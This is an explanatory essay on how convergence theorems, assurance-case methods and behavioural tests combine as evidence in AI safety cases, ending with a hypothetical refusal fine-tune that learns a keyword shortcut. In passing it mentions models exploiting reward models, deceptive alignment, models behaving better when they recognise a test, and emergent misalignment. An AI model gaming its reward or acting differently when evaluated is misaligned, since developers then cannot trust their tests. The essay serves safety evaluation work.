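Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for models above certain capability levels. In earlier published sketches of such cases, the argument was either that a model is unable to cause serious harm or that safeguards would stop it from doing so. Neither argument requires proof that training converged.

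Some safety arguments do not depend on whether training converged, such as the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This argument becomes weaker as models improve, and developers will then need better evidence about what training has taught the models to do.

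## How much weight to give a convergence theorem

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a fine-tuned model before anyone knows if a theorem's conditions held during training, so they need a way to weigh a proof whose assumptions may be false. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) addresses the same problem for physicists' calculations that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth, and its formula also applies to training.

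### The risk outside the proof

Let X be a serious failure and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. A calculation based on that argument gives only the probability of X if A is true. The total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

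Now suppose that a fine-tuned model has a 0.001 chance of causing serious harm if a theorem's assumptions hold and a 0.1 chance if they don't, and that the developer is 70% confident in them. These inputs are only illustrative. The total risk is

0.001 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0307

| Improvement | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.031 |
| A proof ten times tighter (0.0001 instead of 0.001) | 0.030 |
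| 95% confidence in the assumptions | 0.006 |
| A safeguard that cuts the risk to 0.01 if the assumptions fail | 0.004 |

A perfect proof would remove only 0.0007 of the risk. Testing the assumptions until confidence in them reaches 95% would remove about 0.025, if the tests come out well. For a developer who was already 99.9% confident in the assumptions, a perfect proof would remove more risk than further testing, because most of the remaining risk would be in the first term. The few existing measurements of the PL condition and smoothness do not justify that much confidence for a large language model.

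Ord and colleagues estimate P(A) by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, the specific model is adequate and the calculation is correct. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows why the model needs its own check. The designers understood the physics but left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

For a convergence theorem, the model is the theorem's description of the loss and the algorithm, and the calculation is the proof. If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.99, their product is about 0.70. Checking the proof by computer could raise the last factor to nearly 1, but the product would still be only about 0.71. Raising the middle factor to 0.95 would bring the product to 0.89.

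### Adding the risk of an unwanted optimum

So far, the calculation treats a converged model as almost certainly safe. But training can satisfy every condition and still end at a degenerate optimum, or at a solution that fits the training data and behaves badly elsewhere. Let d be the probability of such an outcome when the assumptions hold, and suppose that it causes serious harm half the time. If c is the developer's confidence in the assumptions, the total risk becomes

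P(X) = c[(1 − d) × 0.001 + d × 0.5] + (1 − c) × 0.1

| Chance of an unwanted solution, d | Total risk with c = 70% | Total risk with c = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 0.101 | 0.101 |

With d at 5%, extra confidence in the assumptions reduces the risk by less than 40%, compared with about 80% when d is zero. When d is 20%, extra confidence makes no difference, and above 20% it increases the risk, because a run that doesn't reach the optimum may not find the exploit either. The 20% threshold depends on the invented inputs. In reality, a run that violates the assumptions can also find an exploit, so the 0.1 would probably rise along with d.

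### How safety engineers record assumptions

Safety engineers have long had to combine proofs with uncertain assumptions. They set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a category that includes safety cases. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a method in which each step of the argument has a claim, supporting subclaims and a "sideclaim" that states the conditions under which the step is valid. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) explains that the method keeps these conditions separate because they are often the main source of remaining doubt.

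A convergence theorem would fit into such a case as follows:

- Claim: the final training loss is within 0.01 of its minimum.
- Subclaim: a correct proof guarantees this after 10,000 steps for a loss with the stated β and μ.
- Sideclaim: the loss satisfied both conditions throughout this run, and the developer used the algorithm in the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim. If the developer is 99% sure of the proof and 70% sure of the sideclaim, the result is 69%. But they do this only after reviewers have accepted every step as logically sound. Reviewers who did not believe the sideclaim would stop and ask for measurements, so an untested PL assumption should never be given a percentage.

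Before calculating confidence, reviewers also look for defeaters, which are stated reasons why part of the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, and each has a counterpart in fine-tuning:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a longer run that reached a much lower loss.
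- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the developer may have calculated μ by using the run's own final loss as L*.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap between the premises and the conclusion, such as a proof about exact gradient descent when the developer used AdamW.

One way to score the result is to count how many defeaters the developer has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains this method but notes that it doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A developer could score nine out of ten even if the unresolved defeater is that nobody tested the PL condition. Developers could also pad the list with trivial doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reason for each defeater and its potential impact, especially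 when someone dismisses it.

Even specialists do not yet use these methods routinely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks. It cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, and it leaves open whether the resulting probabilities are worth the effort.

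### Combining a proof with tests

A developer might hope that a proof and tests together would give more confidence than either alone. If two arguments for the same claim fail independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the doubts each leaves. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate code analysis gives 90%. The combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

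They then multiply by 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two arguments are adequate and independent, which leaves 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. If only independence is in doubt, this calculation is too pessimistic, because testing would still give 95% confidence even if the second argument added nothing. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) accumulates evidence from independent sources and averages evidence from dependent ones.

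Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how dependence between two arguments for the same claim affects the confidence they give together. They modelled a safety system that should fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One argument is a proof that the system meets its written specification. The other is 4,602 tests without a failure, judged by an "oracle", a procedure that decides whether each response is correct. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too. In one example, each argument alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%, compared with the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the doubts as if the arguments were independent.

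In another example, adding a successful proof to successful tests lowered confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. Under the example's assumptions, a system would rarely pass verification against a correct specification but always pass against an incorrect one, so the successful proof raised the probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts' beliefs would produce this effect.

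A very high reward can be a bad sign for the same reason. If honest answers seldom earn the maximum reward and a model suddenly earns it almost every time, the model may have found an exploit. Tests graded by the same reward model would fail to detect the problem, just as a faulty oracle would.

The proof in Littlewood and Wright's model is about what the system does, so it supports the same claim as the tests. A convergence theorem is about the training loss, so multiplying the doubt left by the theorem by the doubt left by behavioural tests would be a mistake unless the developer also had an argument that low loss leads to safe behaviour.

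### Criticism of alignment safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case without many of the practices that make it useful. They mainly object that these researchers concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. A safety case for that decision can amount to saying that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines before release, but they also rely on design decisions that reduced the risk of failure throughout development.

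Feakins and colleagues also criticize one published case for attaching evidence to a claim about cyberattacks without explaining why the evidence supported the claim. A developer who cites a convergence theorem as evidence for the claim "the model will refuse dangerous requests" makes the same mistake.

Their alternative starts by identifying hazardous events. For each one, developers record what they did about it during development, at deployment and afterwards, and who accepted the remaining risk. In the worked example, the hazardous events are deceptive alignment and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evidence about convergence would belong under development, as part of explaining how training reduces one of these hazards.

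The criticism of deployment-only cases is fair, but alignment researchers have a good reason for relying on tests. Aircraft engineers know a lot about how design choices affect failure rates, whereas nobody can yet predict from a training recipe how often a language model will misbehave. The debate-based sketch is an exception, since its argument runs from training to behaviour, and it is weakest at the steps where that knowledge is missing. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods will cope with large general-purpose networks, because engineers have long questioned whether such methods are practical even for more modest software.

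Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, likewise rate formal proofs about a model's behaviour as potentially strong evidence but not very practical. They expect the weakest point of such a proof to be its assumptions, which may not hold in the real world, and they know of no formal property that would be enough to show that a model is trustworthy.

### When success excuses a false assumption

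A theory with a false assumption can still be useful. Ord and colleagues require only that a model be adequate, meaning it predicts the relevant features with the required precision. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, though not for calculating electron orbitals.

Philosophers and economists disagree about how strong this defence is. Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. Daniel Hausman replied in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) by comparing a theory to a used car. A road test is useful, but it covers only some conditions, and inspecting the engine helps the buyer judge how the car will perform in others. Similarly, knowing which assumptions are false helps researchers judge where a successful theory might fail.

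Ernan McMullin suggested a further test in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). If a simplified model has captured something real, making its assumptions more accurate should improve its predictions. A model of falling bodies that ignores air resistance passes, because adding air resistance brings its predictions closer to what happens.

The convex theory that Schaipp and colleagues used to choose learning rates does well by Friedman's standard. McMullin's test is harder to apply because Schaipp and colleagues could not explain why the theory works, so it is unclear which correction should improve it. Hausman's point is the most relevant to fine-tuning because, without an explanation, we can't tell whether predictions that succeeded in pre-training would also succeed there.

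Even Friedman's standard, which judges a theory by the accuracy of its predictions, gives no support to a claim about safe behaviour, because convergence theory predicts only loss.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure of evidence that makes this precise. For a claim C and evidence E, it is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Let C be the claim that a model refuses harmful requests in general. If 95% of training runs converge whether or not C is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, so convergence is no evidence for or against C. However, some models may be unsafe because their training stalled. If 95% of safe models but only 80% of unsafe ones converged, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, enough to raise confidence in C from 90% to 91.4%.

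Behavioural tests are much better at telling models apart. A model that answers 0.1% of harmful requests has a 72% chance of refusing all 330 requests in a test, while one that answers 5% has a chance of about one in 22 million.

### An ordered assessment

The questions below start with those a reviewer can answer by reading the theorem and the training code. If either of the first two has a bad answer, the theorem guarantees nothing about the run, and the reviewer can go straight to what the developer observed.

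| | Question | Evidence that answers it | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the theorem guarantee, and for which training step? | The statement of the theorem | A small gradient at some unknown step, when the developer will deploy the last one |
| 2 | Does it cover the loss and the algorithm used? | The training code | The proof is for exact gradient descent, and the run used AdamW |
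| 3 | Did the conditions hold during the run? | PL ratios with a low and a high value of L*, and curvature measured along the path | "We make the standard assumptions" |
| 4 | Is the guarantee useful for a run of this length? | Values of β, μ and the step size | A guarantee that needs 690 million steps |
| 5 | How low did the loss get? | Longer runs, other seeds and, for LoRA, the singular values of the update | A longer run reaches a much lower loss |
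| 6 | Would the developer want the best-scoring solution? | A search for bad answers with high scores, judged by people who do not rely on the reward model | An exploit that outscores every honest answer |
| 7 | Do solutions with similar loss behave alike? | Tests of several runs on unfamiliar inputs | Similar losses and very different refusal rates |
| 8 | What supports the safety claim if the theorem fails? | Behavioural tests and safeguards | Nothing |

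The answer to the fifth question often makes the theorem unnecessary. If the loss cannot be negative and has fallen to 0.001, it is within 0.001 of its minimum whatever the PL constant is. A theorem is more useful when the minimum is unknown and longer runs are too expensive, or when the developer must choose settings before training.

### A hypothetical LoRA safety fine-tune

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. The dataset pairs 1,000 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. The developer trains 4.2 million parameters with rank-8 LoRA for 1,500 steps, using AdamW and random batches. A document submitted for review cites a theorem that gradient descent reaches the global minimum under smoothness and the PL condition, and concludes that the model "will reliably refuse". The figures here are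 invented.

The theorem has a strong conclusion because it bounds the loss at the last step. But it covers exact gradient descent, which the developer did not use. It also requires the PL inequality to hold everywhere, and for LoRA the inequality fails at the point where both matrices are zero. P(A) in the risk formula is therefore zero, so the total risk equals the risk when the argument is unsound, which the theorem cannot be used to estimate.

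The developer replies that a local version of the theorem might still describe the run. The kernel proof cannot support that claim, because the run must fit far more outputs than it has trainable parameters. The reviewer asks for measurements instead.

The original run reduced the loss from 1.40 to 0.41, and its final gradient had length 0.02. The best of several longer runs reached a loss of 0.40. The PL ratio at the end of the original run was 0.02 if the minimum loss L* is taken to be 0.40, and 0.0005 if it is taken to be 0. Curvature along the path reached 1,000. Even if the PL constant μ were 0.02 throughout, the theorem would guarantee only a 3% reduction in excess loss after 1,500 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1/1,000. The actual run removed about 99% of the excess over 0.40.

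Training therefore seems to have worked, and the longer runs are better evidence of this than the theorem is. There is also no sign of a bad full-rank solution, since three of the LoRA update's singular values are large and the other five are close to zero.

The reviewer then finds that 940 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the data contain one of a dozen obvious words, such as "bomb". A model could reach a low loss by learning to refuse requests with those words. To check for this, the developer trains five models with different random seeds and tests each on 1,000 new harmful requests in direct language and another 1,000 that avoid the obvious words.

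| Seed | Final training loss | Direct requests refused | Rephrased requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 99% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 98% | 64% |

The reviewer rejects the claim. Even the best model answers 7% of the rephrased requests, and training loss does not distinguish it from the model that answers 36%. A tighter theorem would not change this decision. The developer should add rephrased requests to the training data, include harmless requests that contain the obvious words, and test the new model on requests that were not used to make these changes.

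### What the theorem is good for

Convergence theory could still have helped this developer, for example by suggesting how to change the learning rate for a longer run, as in Schaipp and colleagues' experiments. A short trial can check the suggestion with little compute. If the suggestion is wrong, the developer loses some computing time.

Theorems also identify quantities worth monitoring: the curvature along the update (from the descent argument), the gradient noise (from the theory of random batches), and the smallest singular value of the update (from the LoRA theorem). A sudden change in one of these can warn of a failing run, even if the theorem's exact bound does not apply.

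Evidence of convergence can also rule out too little training as a cause of bad behaviour. In the example, the loss was already within 0.01 of the best that longer runs could find, so more training on the same data was unlikely to fix the refusals, and the developer had reason to change the data instead. A developer who infers safe behaviour from convergence also assumes that the other possible causes are absent, which this evidence did not show.

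### Testing the model, the seeds or the training process

Behavioural tests examine the model the developer will deploy. Their main weakness is that real inputs may differ from the test inputs. Clymer and colleagues give the example of users who collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) than the evaluators did. Some inputs may also be too rare to appear in a test but still occur in deployment. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than usual.

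Training with several seeds shows whether good behaviour depends on chance, but a few runs give only a loose bound. If five runs all pass, up to 45% of seeds could still produce a bad model, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 runs that all pass. Runs with different seeds also share the same data and objective, so they may all have the same fault. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, training on wrong advice caused broad misalignment across seeds.

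Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing the process that produces the model. In his talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), he describes running the same training code in many simulated environments. Each environment has its own synthetic training data, simulated people, and a program that decides whether the outcome counts as a failure. Researchers can let a simulated disaster run its course, which they could not do with a real one. If the process succeeds in enough environments drawn from some distribution, it will probably succeed in another drawn from the same distribution.

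The three methods would support different conclusions from 300 trials without a failure:

| What the developer repeats | Conclusion at 95% confidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests to one model | The model fails on at most about 1% of similar requests | Real requests are different |
| Fine-tuning with new seeds | At most about 1% of seeds produce a model that fails the tests | The data or the tests have a fault |
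| The whole training process in new environments | The process fails in at most about 1% of similar environments | The real world is unlike the simulations |

The work required rises steeply from the first row to the last. Three hundred test requests might take minutes, while Kalai's method would need 300 training runs and a convincing simulation for each. Kalai acknowledges that this would be expensive and that it is hard to find a distribution from which the real world is a plausible sample. There was no paper on the proposal at the time of the talk.

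Kalai's guarantee depends on an assumption about the real world, much as a convergence theorem depends on smoothness and the PL condition, but Kalai's guarantee concerns the failures developers want to prevent. For fine-tuning, a version that takes fewer resources could keep the training code fixed and vary the dataset and the pretrained model. In the hypothetical case, some of those datasets would have contained fewer obvious words, and comparing the resulting models could have exposed the keyword shortcut before the developer trained the final model.
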